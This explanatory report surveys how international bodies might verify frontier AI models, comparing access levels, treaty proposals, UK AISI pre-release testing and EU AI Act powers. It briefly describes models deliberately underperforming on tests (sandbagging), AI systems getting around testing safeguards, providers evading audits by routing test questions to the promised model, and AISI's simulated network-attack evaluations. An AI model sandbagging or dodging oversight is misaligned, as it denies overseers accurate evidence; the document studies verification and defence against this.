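# Giving international bodies access to frontier AI models for verification

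## What would an international body check, and what access would it need?

International verification of frontier AI is the proposal that an organisation acting for several states should check what the most capable AI models can do, and whether the companies and governments behind them keep the rules they have accepted. Much of the thinking borrows from nuclear arms control. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, works to ensure that states do not divert nuclear technology to military ends, and *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines what each of the agency's tools could offer to AI. With AI, though, inspectors would usually be checking a file that a private company keeps on machines it controls, and anyone who took a copy would have the whole model. The minimum access an inspector needs therefore matters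 a good deal.

### Models, weights and servers

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a paper from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI) in London, lists GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as examples, though such lists become outdated within months. Training produces a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine how the model turns an input into an output. The working model consists of the weights and the code to run them.

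Most people use a model without having its weights. They type a question into an app, or their software sends it through an application programming interface (API), and the company runs the model on its own servers and sends back text. The company can log or filter the exchange, cap the number of questions, replace the model overnight or close the account. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model unmonitored on their own hardware, train the safeguards out of it and pass it on, and the developer cannot get it back. Developers of "open-weight" models publish the weights, so anyone can do this. The dispute over international access is mostly about closed models, whose weights stay with the company. An inspector who works through the company's servers has to trust the company to run the actual model under inspection. The company could hand over a copy of the weights instead, but it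 would then have to trust the inspector never to lose it.

Hurel and colleagues also distinguish a model from a system. A chat product, for example, is a system that combines a model with instructions, filters and tools. The same model can be used in many systems with quite different risks, so a finding about the model alone may not hold for the product, or vice versa.

### Verification and evaluation

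An evaluation tests what a model can do or how it behaves. Verification is the broader task of checking, with evidence the checker can trust, whether a claim about a model or about compliance with a rule is true. For example, a developer might report an evaluation in which its new model did badly on questions about making pathogens. To verify that result, an outsider would want to know whether the developer tested the model it is about to sell, and whether anyone deliberately made the model do badly.

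Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, name three conditions for a sound test of another country's model. The evaluator must be testing the right model, the model's weights and the evaluator's test questions must stay secret, and the tests must measure the property they are supposed to measure. They consider the first two fairly narrow engineering problems, though they doubt that existing chips would withstand a determined state. They think making the tests effective is a long scientific project. The emphasis on secrecy is common in this literature. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative says an ideal scheme would show one actor that another is following the rules while keeping the most important secrets of both secure.

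*Verification of Frontier AI*, a six-page brief published by the UN Scientific Advisory Board in June 2025, explains why states might want verification. Major powers increasingly treat frontier AI as a matter of national security, and the board sees a real risk of an arms race. It argues that a trusted way to check developers' claims would give governments a common source of information about what AI can do and where it is heading, and could make the technology easier to share. Verification could also expose breaches of an agreement, deter them, and let a party that is complying prove it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), adds that a state that holds back alone may fall behind and still suffer from accidents caused by states that did not.

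The brief presents the views of independent scientists, not those of the UN. It also acknowledges that many properties of frontier models would remain hard to verify even with better access. Even the models' developers find these properties hard to verify, because the science of reading a model's inner workings is not yet good enough.

### Who would do the checking

The phrase "international body" covers several rather different institutions. What separates them, for present purposes, is where their right to look would come from.

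A UN-type agency would get its access from a treaty. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) sketches an International AI Agency that would set safeguard standards, promote access and benefit-sharing, and carry out monitoring and inspections. The UN has not set up anything like this so far. Its 40-member Independent Scientific Panel on AI has the task of assessing AI's effects on economies and societies, according to the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026). That work involves reviewing evidence and does not require access to data centres.

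An EU institution would rely on legislation. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" to evaluate them for dangerous capabilities, and the accompanying Code of Practice commits its signatories to give independent external evaluators sufficient access, information, time and resources. A club of allied governments would rely on an agreement among its members. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* discusses one such club, a US-led partnership. Allies trust each other more easily, but if the club left out China, its own inspections could not show what Chinese developers are doing.

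The remaining kind of checker is a national institute that tests foreign models. Though not an international body, it faces the same obstacle when the developer is in another jurisdiction. According to Hurel and colleagues, the UK's AI Security Institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025. Since 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has had the task of examining adversaries' AI systems for backdoors and other covert behaviour. An institute can download a foreign model if it is open-weight. If the model is closed, the institute needs the developer's cooperation for any access beyond what an ordinary customer gets.

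RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* distinguishes governments, which claim a right to see and assess a model, from independent evaluators, whose role is to provide assurance. An international body would partly fill both roles, which is one reason schemes written for private evaluators would need adjustment before being applied to it.

### What each claim demands

Hurel and colleagues use three levels of access from Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues' *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026). With black-box access, the evaluator sends inputs, reads outputs and gets basic documentation. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's internals, such as the probabilities it assigned to each fragment of text, and fuller documentation of training and safeguards. White-box access opens everything, including the weights, the internal activity as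 the model computes, and the training data. These levels are still the clearest vocabulary available, although Hurel and colleagues wrote for private evaluators of closed models, left government regulators out of their scope, and had Google's support for the project.

The boundaries between black-box, grey-box and white-box access are not settled. Hurel and colleagues count fine-tuning, which means training a model further on a small set of chosen examples, as grey-box access, while Charnock and colleagues include it in their definition of white-box access. Charnock and colleagues classify access to a version of the model with its refusals removed as black-box because it returns only text. But the developer has to supply something the public never receives, which is a fair reason to treat it as grey-box. A treaty that promised only "grey-box access" would invite disputes over what that includes.

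Charnock and colleagues match the level of access to the size of the change a developer is making: black-box for a minor update, grey-box for a significant jump in capability, and white-box for a step-change or when the decision to release depends on the result. An international body would more likely start from a specific claim someone has made. The access demands, sorted by claim, are as follows.

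| Claim | Least access that could settle it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The model lacks a dangerous ability | Grey-box for a provisional answer; white-box where much hangs on it | Testers ask a version without refusals to break into a mock company network |
| Its safeguards work | Black-box, on the product as customers get it | Testers spend two weeks trying to coax weapon instructions out of the chat app |
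| The model in use is the one that was tested | Records that tie the tested file to the running one | An inspector compares the fingerprint of the file tested in March with that of the file serving customers in June |
| A training limit was kept | Records and data-centre inspection | Inspectors compare the chip-hours a site could have supplied with the jobs its operator declared |
| A deployment limit was kept | Records and data-centre inspection | A developer has promised to keep a model in-house until tests are done, and inspectors check the servers for outside users |

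**Dangerous abilities.** A single success shows that a model has a dangerous ability, and testers can observe it with black-box access. Repeated failures are much weaker evidence that the ability is absent, since the model may have refused, the testers may have asked badly, or the developer or the model itself may have held performance down on purpose (sandbagging). Deeper access can help rule out some of these explanations. Testers can eliminate refusals by using a version of the model without them. Seeing the model's intermediate reasoning helps them tell a refusal or deliberate underperformance from a real limit, and fine-tuning can bring out abilities that ordinary questions miss. Even with white-box access, testers can only judge that an ability is absent, not prove it. Scher and Thiergart think that for sufficiently advanced systems it may be impossible to show that testers have drawn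 out everything a model can do.

The length of an inspector's access matters as much as its depth. An inspector with full access for four days may learn less than one with partial access for a month. Charnock and colleagues, whose scale for evaluation time tops out at more than 20 working days, report that the UK institute and Apollo Research, a private evaluator, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

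The claim that a model's safeguards work is the easiest to test, because inspectors can use the same product that attackers see. "Work" has to mean something like "held against this much effort by people this skilled", and rate limits on an ordinary account may prevent inspectors from making enough attempts for a meaningful result. Black-box testing also can't show why a safeguard failed. Baker and colleagues give the example of a model that turns out to be open to malicious use: an outsider cannot tell whether somebody trained the safeguards away or they were too weak to begin with. The cause hardly matters if the rule concerns the outcome, but an inspector checking a rule about what the developer did needs the records.

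**The same model.** Scher and Thiergart note that developers often modify a model between the external tests and the public release. A developer can therefore be wrong, without any bad faith, in claiming that the released model is the one that was tested. The direct check is to compare hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and it changes if anything in the file changes. Matching hashes from the test and the live servers would show that the models are the same, provided the inspector can trust the machine that reports them.

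Without such access, an inspector might not be able to identify a model from its answers alone. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) studies the commercial version of this problem, in which a provider sells one model and secretly serves a cheaper one. Earlier work had trained text classifiers to tell different models apart with about 98 per cent accuracy. When Cai and colleagues used such classifiers to distinguish a model from a compressed copy of itself, accuracy fell to around 50 per cent, no better than guessing. A provider can also serve the promised model for a share *p* of requests and a substitute for the rest. The answers then follow the distribution *p* · P(promised) + (1 − *p*) · P(substitute), and the closer *p* is to 1, the harder the substitution is to detect. Worse, a provider that recognises test questions can send those to the promised model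 and everything else to the substitute.

Newer methods extract more information from text alone. *API-TAIL* (2026) scores each reply by how typical it is of the claimed model, then counts the replies that remain atypical after allowing for legitimate differences in settings. An audit takes 200 requests and costs less than 16 US cents in API charges. However, the auditor must run the claimed model locally to score the replies. This was possible in the paper's tests because they used downloadable models. To audit a closed model, the inspector would need a copy of it, which the developer does not want to hand over.

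**Training and deployment limits.** Questioning a model cannot establish how much computing went into it or how many copies of it are running. To check a limit on training, the inspector has to count the chips, work out how much computing they could have done, subtract the work that the operator has declared and the inspector has confirmed, and see whether enough is left over to hide a violation. Declared and actual computing can differ for innocent reasons. Scher and Thiergart give the example of an operator that declares a training run of 10^25 arithmetic operations when the chips performed 1.5 × 10^25, because they repeated some steps to save memory. To check a limit on deployment, the inspector has to know of every running copy and confirm that each one operates under the agreed conditions.

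The UN Scientific Advisory Board considers computing power one of the most promising things to verify, because large training runs need a lot of it, the equipment is bulky and countable, and a single company, TSMC, makes roughly 90 per cent of the most advanced AI chips. The board describes a reporting scheme in which developers would notify their government or an international body before a large training run, and firms that rent out computing power would confirm the notice before granting access. It concedes that developers could evade location-based hardware checks by renting capacity in another jurisdiction. The estimates it collected of what it would take to develop verification hardware good enough for use between states range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility".

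### Why access to a model is only one part

Inspectors can check only the models they know about. Baker and colleagues divide the verification of an agreement into four tasks: confirming that a developer's declarations are accurate, testing whether the declared models and data comply with the rules, checking that known data centres have no undeclared large-scale uses, and checking that there are no hidden data centres. Access to models is mainly useful for the second task, though it also helps with the first. Inspectors who looked only at public products would miss a model that a government or company used in secret, for example for cyberattacks or its own research.

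A party that wants to cheat will choose the method that inspectors are least likely to detect, so the chance of catching it is roughly the chance of detecting that method. Suppose inspectors would detect a falsified test nine times in ten but a hidden data centre only twice in ten. The party would then build the data centre, and white-box access to every declared model would not help inspectors find it. Baker and colleagues limit their scheme to activities that use thousands of high-end chips for months, so it largely excludes smaller uses of a dangerous model.

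Detecting a violation does not by itself stop it. In the nuclear field, the IAEA establishes whether a state has complied and refers apparent breaches to other states, mainly by reporting to the UN Security Council. Those states then decide on a penalty.

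## Who has proposed international access, and on what terms?

Researchers published several detailed designs for an international AI body between 2023 and 2025. The political proposals of 2026 have much more powerful backers but are far less detailed. It helps to compare them by asking who would get access to the models, how deep that access would go, whether the models' holder would have to grant it, what the holder would receive in return, and what would happen if the holder refused.

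The holder isn't always obvious. OpenAI has its models' weights, but only a state can join a treaty. Most of the designs therefore direct their rewards and penalties at states and rely on each state to make its own companies comply. A reward that appeals to a government may not benefit the company that has to give access to its servers.

### Access by agreement with developers

The mildest arrangement would be a contract between an international body and a developer. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, discuss it in a survey of possible institutions. Several of the contributors worked at Google DeepMind or OpenAI, and they do not claim that their grouping is the best one. They describe four bodies:

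- A Commission on Frontier AI would assess the evidence on risks and opportunities, much as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for the climate.
- An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set safety standards, help countries apply them and possibly monitor compliance.
- A Frontier AI Collaborative would buy or build advanced AI and supply it to countries that lack it.
- An AI Safety Project would bring together researchers, computing power and models to work on making AI safer.

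The AI Safety Project has the clearest need for access to models, which it would get through agreements with leading developers. The depth of access would depend on the research. Ho and colleagues think researchers can use an API to develop evaluations and methods for provoking a model into misbehaving. Studying a model's inner workings requires its weights and architecture, but may not require the newest model. Older models would be less useful to inspectors, because states deciding whether to worry about a forthcoming model would learn little from a study of last year's.

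Developers would have reasons to be wary of granting access. Ho and colleagues warn that participants might copy a model's weights, train another model to imitate it using its outputs (distillation), or learn enough about its design to rebuild it. They suggest limiting membership and dividing up information so that few people see all of it, but say that agreements giving adequate access may still be hard to negotiate. They propose no penalty for developers that decline. It is also unclear what developers would gain by agreeing. Member states might jointly own any commercially valuable inventions or license them cheaply, but that would reward the states rather than the developer that supplied the model.

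The Governance Organization comes closer to an inspectorate. Ho and colleagues describe several ways it could monitor compliance. States could report on their own compliance, as they do under the Paris Agreement on climate change. The organisation could review whether each country has adopted and enforced the right rules, as international bodies do for aviation, shipping and money laundering. Or it could detect and inspect large data centres, as the IAEA does with nuclear sites. More intrusive methods would be harder to agree on. The paper lists audits and evaluations among the possible monitoring tasks, but does not say what access to a model they would involve.

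States that joined might receive money and technical help, computing power, or AI systems from the Collaborative. Members might close their markets to AI products from states that stayed out. Ho and colleagues compare this with aviation, where countries refuse flights from jurisdictions without international certification.

Developers would have the most to gain from the Collaborative, which could pay them for access to their systems or fund new ones. Gavi, the vaccine alliance, negotiates bulk purchases for poorer countries in a similar way. However, the Collaborative would be paying to use the models, which does not require seeing the weights. Ho and colleagues think such a body would probably do safety research too and could grow into the AI Safety Project. A large customer might then have some leverage to ask for deeper access, although Ho and colleagues do not make that argument.

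### Access through national regulators

An international body could also work without any access to the models. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would certify states, leaving companies and individual AI projects to national authorities. A small group of founding states would agree on minimum standards and on a procedure for judging whether a country's regulation meets them. A country could fail because its rules were too lax or because it did not enforce them.

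In *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, Trager, Kreps and Harack propose penalising jurisdictions that fail certification by restricting trade with them. To be certified, a state would have to promise to ban imports of goods that contain AI from uncertified jurisdictions. The standards could also require it to stop exporting AI inputs, such as specialised chips, to those jurisdictions. A state would therefore have to help penalise uncertified jurisdictions to keep its own certificate.

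Suppose countries A and B have certificates and C does not. A carmaker in C that uses C's driving software could not sell its cars in A or B. A carmaker in B that bought the same software would also lose its market in A, because the ban applies to AI anywhere in the supply chain. If the chip rule also applied, A's manufacturers could not supply C's data centres. Even a fairly small founding group could make staying out expensive if outsiders relied enough on its members as customers or suppliers.

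The summary by Trager, Kreps and Harack mentions no access to models for the IAIO. Any testing would presumably fall to national regulators. This would spare developers from opening their models to foreign inspectors and be easier for governments to accept. But the IAIO would be judging a country's regulation without direct evidence about any particular model. If a regulator was lenient with its country's leading developer, the IAIO might see a sound law, a full set of reports and no sign of a problem.

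The proposal also excludes AI that states build for military or intelligence purposes, which Trager and colleagues expect to need a different approach. A certificate would therefore give other countries no assurance about a government's secret models.

### Inspectors backed by control of chips

Haydn Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes an International AI Agency that would go further than the IAIO by monitoring companies and facilities as well as national rules, though Belfield sees the difference as one of degree. He shares the UN Scientific Advisory Board's view that computing power is a promising thing to check, so the agency would mostly monitor data centres.

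The agency would acquire its powers gradually. National institutes would first test models and share their results, and international summits would turn good practice into common standards. The agency would then start with simple checks, such as whether companies had published the safety documents they promised and whether outside auditors' findings matched those documents. Remote monitoring would follow. In one scheme Belfield describes, a national auditor sends a mathematical challenge to a randomly chosen chip. If the answer comes back late, the chip may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns only whether the chip is in use, not what it is doing.

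On-site inspections would come last. To protect trade secrets, inspectors might check only a random selection of chips or racks for tampering with the remote monitoring. In time, participating states could also let the agency's auditors run evaluations inside data centres. Belfield says national institutes will need controlled access to models, and perhaps to their weights, but he does not say how much access the international agency would have.

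An international AI agency could be too slow to establish inspection rights. Belfield notes that the IAEA's model agreement on inspections came thirteen years after the agency's founding. He assumes that a new generation of frontier models will arrive every one to two years. At that rate, if an AI agency took equally long, six to thirteen generations would be released before its inspectors had a standard right of entry.

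A government could prevent a domestic company that rejected oversight from accumulating the chips needed for a frontier training run. Internationally, a Secure Chips Agreement would do for AI what the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) does for nuclear material. Its members would not export large quantities of the most advanced chips to any state that the agency had not found compliant. They could resume exports to a state that later complied.

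This would probably hurt, because advanced chips go out of date within a few years and a country could not rely on a stockpile for long. The supply chain is also unusually concentrated. Many steps in making AI chips depend on a single company, whereas according to Belfield, each of the goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. The controls would not affect most electronics, since fewer than 1 in 400,000 of all chips produced are the kind in question.

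But the penalty would work much better against some states than others. It depends on the United States and a few allies, which control the key stages of chip production, and the United States is also home to many of the leading developers. If the United States refused to admit inspectors, it is unclear who would cut off its chips. Importers such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia would be far more exposed, and Belfield acknowledges that they might resent it. Withholding new chips also would not disable a model that a country had already trained. Belfield adds that the scheme would be less compelling if better algorithms, or training spread across many sites, made large concentrations of chips less important.

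### One facility in place of many developers

The most radical design would take frontier models out of private hands. In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) propose a treaty that would make one international facility the only place in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a loosely defined term for AI that matches or exceeds people across most kinds of work. They consider it too late to test a finished model, because it may become dangerous during training, so they want overseers who can watch the training and stop it.

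Everyone else would face a limit on the computing power for a training run, and signatory states would order cloud providers to block larger runs. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest a limit of 10^24 arithmetic operations. Belfield estimates that training GPT-4, which was already on the market when Hausenloy and colleagues wrote, took 2 × 10^25, or 20 times as much. The limit would have prevented any company from training another model on that scale, but companies could still develop narrow AI for specific tasks.

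MAGIC's staff would have full access to the models because they would be building them, and no developer could refuse. States would instead need to verify that nobody was training a forbidden model outside MAGIC. The proposal makes signatories responsible for verifying one another's enforcement, and compares this to IAEA-style schemes that could involve entering data centres or testing models after development.

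Member states would not automatically have access to the models either. The facility would be cut off from the internet, and its scientists would undergo background checks, work in separate compartments, and face possible imprisonment for leaks. Staff would vet research before sharing it even with researchers from signatory countries. Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge a conflict between inclusion and security, and suggest that many countries could join the moratorium while few took part in the most sensitive work. A small country with no one inside would have little way to verify MAGIC's claims about what its models could do, and would largely have to trust them.

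In return, signatories would share the benefits. Hausenloy and colleagues expect scientific advances first, for example in medicine, because sharing information with another country costs almost nothing. Economic gains from general-purpose systems might follow if MAGIC judged the systems safe enough. Countries that stayed out, or joined and broke the rules, would lose access to AI chips, chip designs and chipmaking equipment.

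The limit would also become harder to enforce over time. Drawing on earlier estimates, Ho and colleagues say the computing cost of training a model to a fixed standard falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a run that costs $100 million today would cost $1 million in four years, and many more groups could afford it. Under MAGIC, the threshold would keep falling in response, which would bring more and more ordinary computing under the treaty.

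Hausenloy and colleagues explicitly leave aside whether a moratorium is politically feasible. *Taking control* (2023) repeats the proposal alongside a global cap on computing power and argues that the cap would let MAGIC do its research without being drawn into a race. Both texts are more useful for showing what full international control would involve than for predicting what governments might soon accept.

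### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

Political leaders had supported an international body before 2026, usually without saying how it would work. Belfield records that the Pope and the UN Secretary-General were among those who backed an IAEA for AI in 2023, when nobody had yet offered a substantive plan. Anne Bouverot, who led France's AI summit, later called for a World AI Organization to set binding standards for AI systems and their audits.

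The most prominent proposal of 2026 came from Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) appeared on 21 September, around the opening of the UN General Assembly. It warns that the rapid development of frontier models poses serious risks if governments and companies do not manage them properly, and refers to AI systems that had recently got around testing safeguards.

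Reports give different numbers of signatories, partly because some count leaders and others count countries. The Finnish president's press release, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), gives 22 leaders from 20 countries at the launch. A day later, Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026) reported 21 countries and the European Commission. The initiative extended beyond Europe. Its signatories include the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain and Singapore, and South Africa, Kenya, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates also signed.

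The countries that did not sign matter more for access. They include the United States, China, the UK, France, Japan and India. Italy and Poland did not sign either, according to a Greek report, InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026). The signatories were therefore asking for access to models controlled mostly by companies outside their jurisdiction.

The leaders asked companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation, and to give qualified evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They asked governments to coordinate standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and ensure that countries in every region can draw on scientific expertise and trusted evaluation. They asked UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, "enable verification" and bring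 states together when models cross agreed capability thresholds. Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026) quotes much of the wording of these requests.

Access and verification appear in separate requests. The request for access concerns independent evaluators and does not specify whether they would work for a government, a private firm or an international body. The request for an institution mentions verification but not access. Stanciuc summarises the institution's role as verifying compliance, which is more definite than the original wording, "enable" verification. An institution could enable verification by publishing test methods, training national evaluators or sending its own inspectors. It would not need access to a closed model for the first two, but its inspectors might need the weights.

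The Call also doesn't specify the depth of access. It asks for "sufficient" access, which depends on the claim being tested. The leaders want testing to be mandatory, but Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out that the statement is not binding, sets no thresholds and creates neither an agency nor a global testing regime. The Call sets no penalty for developers that ignore it. It promises countries expertise and trusted evaluation, but offers developers nothing specific in return for access.

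Some of this vagueness was deliberate. InfoCom reports that Stubb told Politico he would prefer a new UN body similar to the IAEA, but he left the form open to avoid losing those with reservations about the UN. He hopes that the United States and China will eventually join. The organisers also chose not to ask for a pause or slowdown in AI development. Støre wanted the G7 and the coming British presidency of the G20 to take a larger role, and Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, has said he hopes to broker a global AI agreement during that presidency. A precise demand for model access might have made the coalition smaller, but any later negotiation will have to settle the question of access.

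### Offers and pledges from developers

Leaders of AI companies have also suggested terms. In a Financial Times article in July 2026, Sam Altman of OpenAI offered the technology to nations and companies that "participate and follow the rules". His offer resembles the academic schemes that reward compliant states with AI or chips, but it comes from someone who controls the model. A government that declined would presumably go without. However, the offer concerns use of the technology, which does not necessarily include a right to inspect the model.

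Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has proposed a standards body that would receive models from developers up to 30 days before release. Thirty days would be several times longer than the UK institute had with Claude Sonnet 4.5, but "up to" doesn't guarantee the minimum period that testers need. Because the period counts back from release, it also wouldn't cover a model that a company keeps for its own use.

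Teige (2026) reports in *Finland's AI Safety Push* that on 9 November Finland, other governments, researchers and some of the largest AI companies promised to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and to share warnings about serious incidents. The Paris declaration puts a particular obligation on those who build the models. The companies' participation is an advance on the Call, which leaders issued largely without the states that host those companies. However, a promise to test models does not commit anyone to let an international body check the tests.

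### The terms compared

None of the academic designs specifies both deep access for an international body to a private developer's model and a penalty for refusing that access. The AI Safety Project might get the weights but could not require their release. Most schemes with strong penalties either inspect something else, such as a country's laws or data centres, or replace the private developer altogether. The academic designs and the Call compare as follows on the five questions.

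| Proposal | Who gets access | Depth | Compulsory? | Return | If refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Project (Ho and colleagues) | The project's researchers | API for some work; weights for other work, perhaps on older models | No, by agreement | For developers, left to negotiation; member states may share inventions | No penalty |
| Governance Organization (Ho and colleagues) | Possibly the organisation's monitors | Ranges from self-reports to data-centre inspection; model access unspecified | Only for states that accept monitoring | States may get aid, AI or computing power | Possible import restrictions |
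| IAIO (Trager and colleagues) | The IAIO reviews national regulation | No model access named | Required for certification | States can trade with certified members | Import bans and possible chip export bans |
| International AI Agency (Belfield) | The agency's monitors, later its inspectors | Remote checks, then data centres; depth of model tests unspecified | Required for continued chip supply | States get chips and shared benefits | States lose chip imports; companies may lose chips at home |
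| MAGIC (Hausenloy and colleagues) | The consortium's own staff | Full, because they build the models | Yes, for signatories | States share scientific and economic gains | Loss of chips, designs and equipment |
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | Independent evaluators; none named for the proposed institution | "Sufficient", undefined | Asks for mandatory testing but is not binding | Countries get expertise and trusted evaluation; nothing specific for developers | No penalty |

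## Which public bodies already test models from other countries?

National governments and the EU already do some of what these proposals describe. The UK's AI Security Institute tests American models before release, with the developers' consent. The European Commission has the legal power to demand access, but its reported requests so far have been for information. An international network of national institutes also runs joint tests, mainly on models that are already public. The British arrangement has gone furthest in practice, but events in September 2026 showed that it depends on the White House as well as on the companies.

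### The UK's voluntary access

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and dates from November 2023. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that its roughly 100 staff come from British intelligence, academia and technology companies, and that they have found major safety gaps in every leading model they have tested. They share their findings with the developer, which tries to fix the problems and reports back, so a developer that cooperates can learn of faults before attackers do.

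AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model, and changing this would take legislation (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, 2026). When asked in a July 2025 parliamentary question whether the government planned to give AISI statutory powers, the minister replied that existing regulators were best placed to oversee most AI systems at the point of use (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). That approach does little to address models that are not yet in use.

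Even so, AISI has had considerable access. A minister told the House of Lords in June 2026 that it was one of a handful of organisations with access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before their release (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). AISI also tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before it came out in September.

The AI Security Institute can test Chinese models using their published weights. It reports that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, have cyber abilities similar to those of closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025. Tests like these can't assess models that Chinese companies have built but not released.

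### What a pre-release test can show

The AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, a good example of what early access makes possible. Anthropic had announced the model on 7 April and was sharing it only with selected partners. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, from scouting the network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours.

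Mythos Preview was the first model to finish all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of its 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. The model was still improving as it approached that limit, so a higher limit would probably have raised its score.

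AISI also set shorter "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which the model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden item. Mythos Preview succeeded 73 per cent of the time on the expert-level exercises, none of which any model could complete before April 2025.

The public could not have run these tests because it had no access to the model. Even when a model is on general sale, tests of the public product may be misleading. AISI told Mythos Preview to attack and gave it access to a network. A public chat product might refuse the request, lack the tools to carry it out, or hit a usage limit long before 100 million tokens, so a failure would be weak evidence about the model itself. Early testing also lets a government learn what a model can do while few people have it, so the government has some time to warn those who defend computer networks.

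Testers can run this kind of test without the weights. They need to send instructions, let the model run commands and watch what happens, which is black-box access, or grey-box if the developer relaxes the safeguards. AISI's success in getting models to test is therefore little evidence about whether developers would agree to the deeper inspection that some claims require.

The simulation was also easier than many real targets, because it had no active defenders and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had a way in, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. The model failed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which represents an industrial control system. This failure is hard to interpret because the model got stuck in the office-computing part and never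 properly reached the industrial equipment.

About a month later, AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview. It completed "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10, according to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. With so few attempts, the rise from three to six on "The Last Ones" could easily be chance (two-sided Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.37). But no model had completed "Cooling Tower" before, so one of April's main findings was already out of date, although the model had kept its name. An inspector who saw a model only once before its release would have missed the change.

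### The EU's legal powers

The EU can legally require developers to give it access to their models. The AI Act applies to companies that put general-purpose models on the EU market, wherever they are based. The Commission enforces these rules through its AI Office, and its powers over the models' developers took effect on 2 August 2026. Four of the Act's articles matter most for access.

| Article | What the Commission may do | Main conditions |
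|---|---|---|
| 91 | Request the documents that the Act makes developers keep, and other information it needs to judge compliance | It must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline and warn of possible fines |
| 92 | Evaluate a model, or appoint independent experts to do so, and request access to it | The information already gathered must be insufficient, or the aim must be to investigate systemic risks |
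| 93 | Request steps to comply with the Act or reduce risks, or have the model restricted, withdrawn or recalled | The measure must be necessary and appropriate; risk-reduction measures require serious concerns arising from an evaluation |
| 101 | Fine the developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The breach must be intentional or negligent |

Article 92 lets the Commission request access through APIs or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". This clearly covers black-box testing and some access beyond it. The article does not mention weights, though "further appropriate technical means" could well include them. A developer might argue that an evaluation doesn't need a copy of the weights, but the Commission could avoid that argument by asking to inspect them on the developer's own machines.

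A developer that refuses access under Article 92 risks a fine under Article 101. The maximum would be €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion, and €15 million for any company with a turnover below €500 million. Such fines are large enough to matter, but a developer could respond by keeping a model out of the EU.

The Act's reach depends heavily on whether a model is on the EU market. It excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, so a model that its developer uses only internally, or offers only to American organisations, might fall outside the Commission's powers. That would be a serious gap, since the most capable models may spend months in restricted use. Models on the market before August 2025 also have a transitional period to comply.

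### What the Commission has asked for

The European Commission first used its investigatory powers under the EU AI Act in late August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August, while Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, says the first requests went out on 24 August. Mondaq describes two sets of requests. One asked developers about safety, security, independent external evaluation and how they monitor models after release. The other, on copyright, went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data.

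Press reports sometimes treat the two sets as one. For instance, Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) describes the Commission as reviewing answers from more than 30 companies about safety and security. According to Mondaq, the number of companies that received safety questions is not public.

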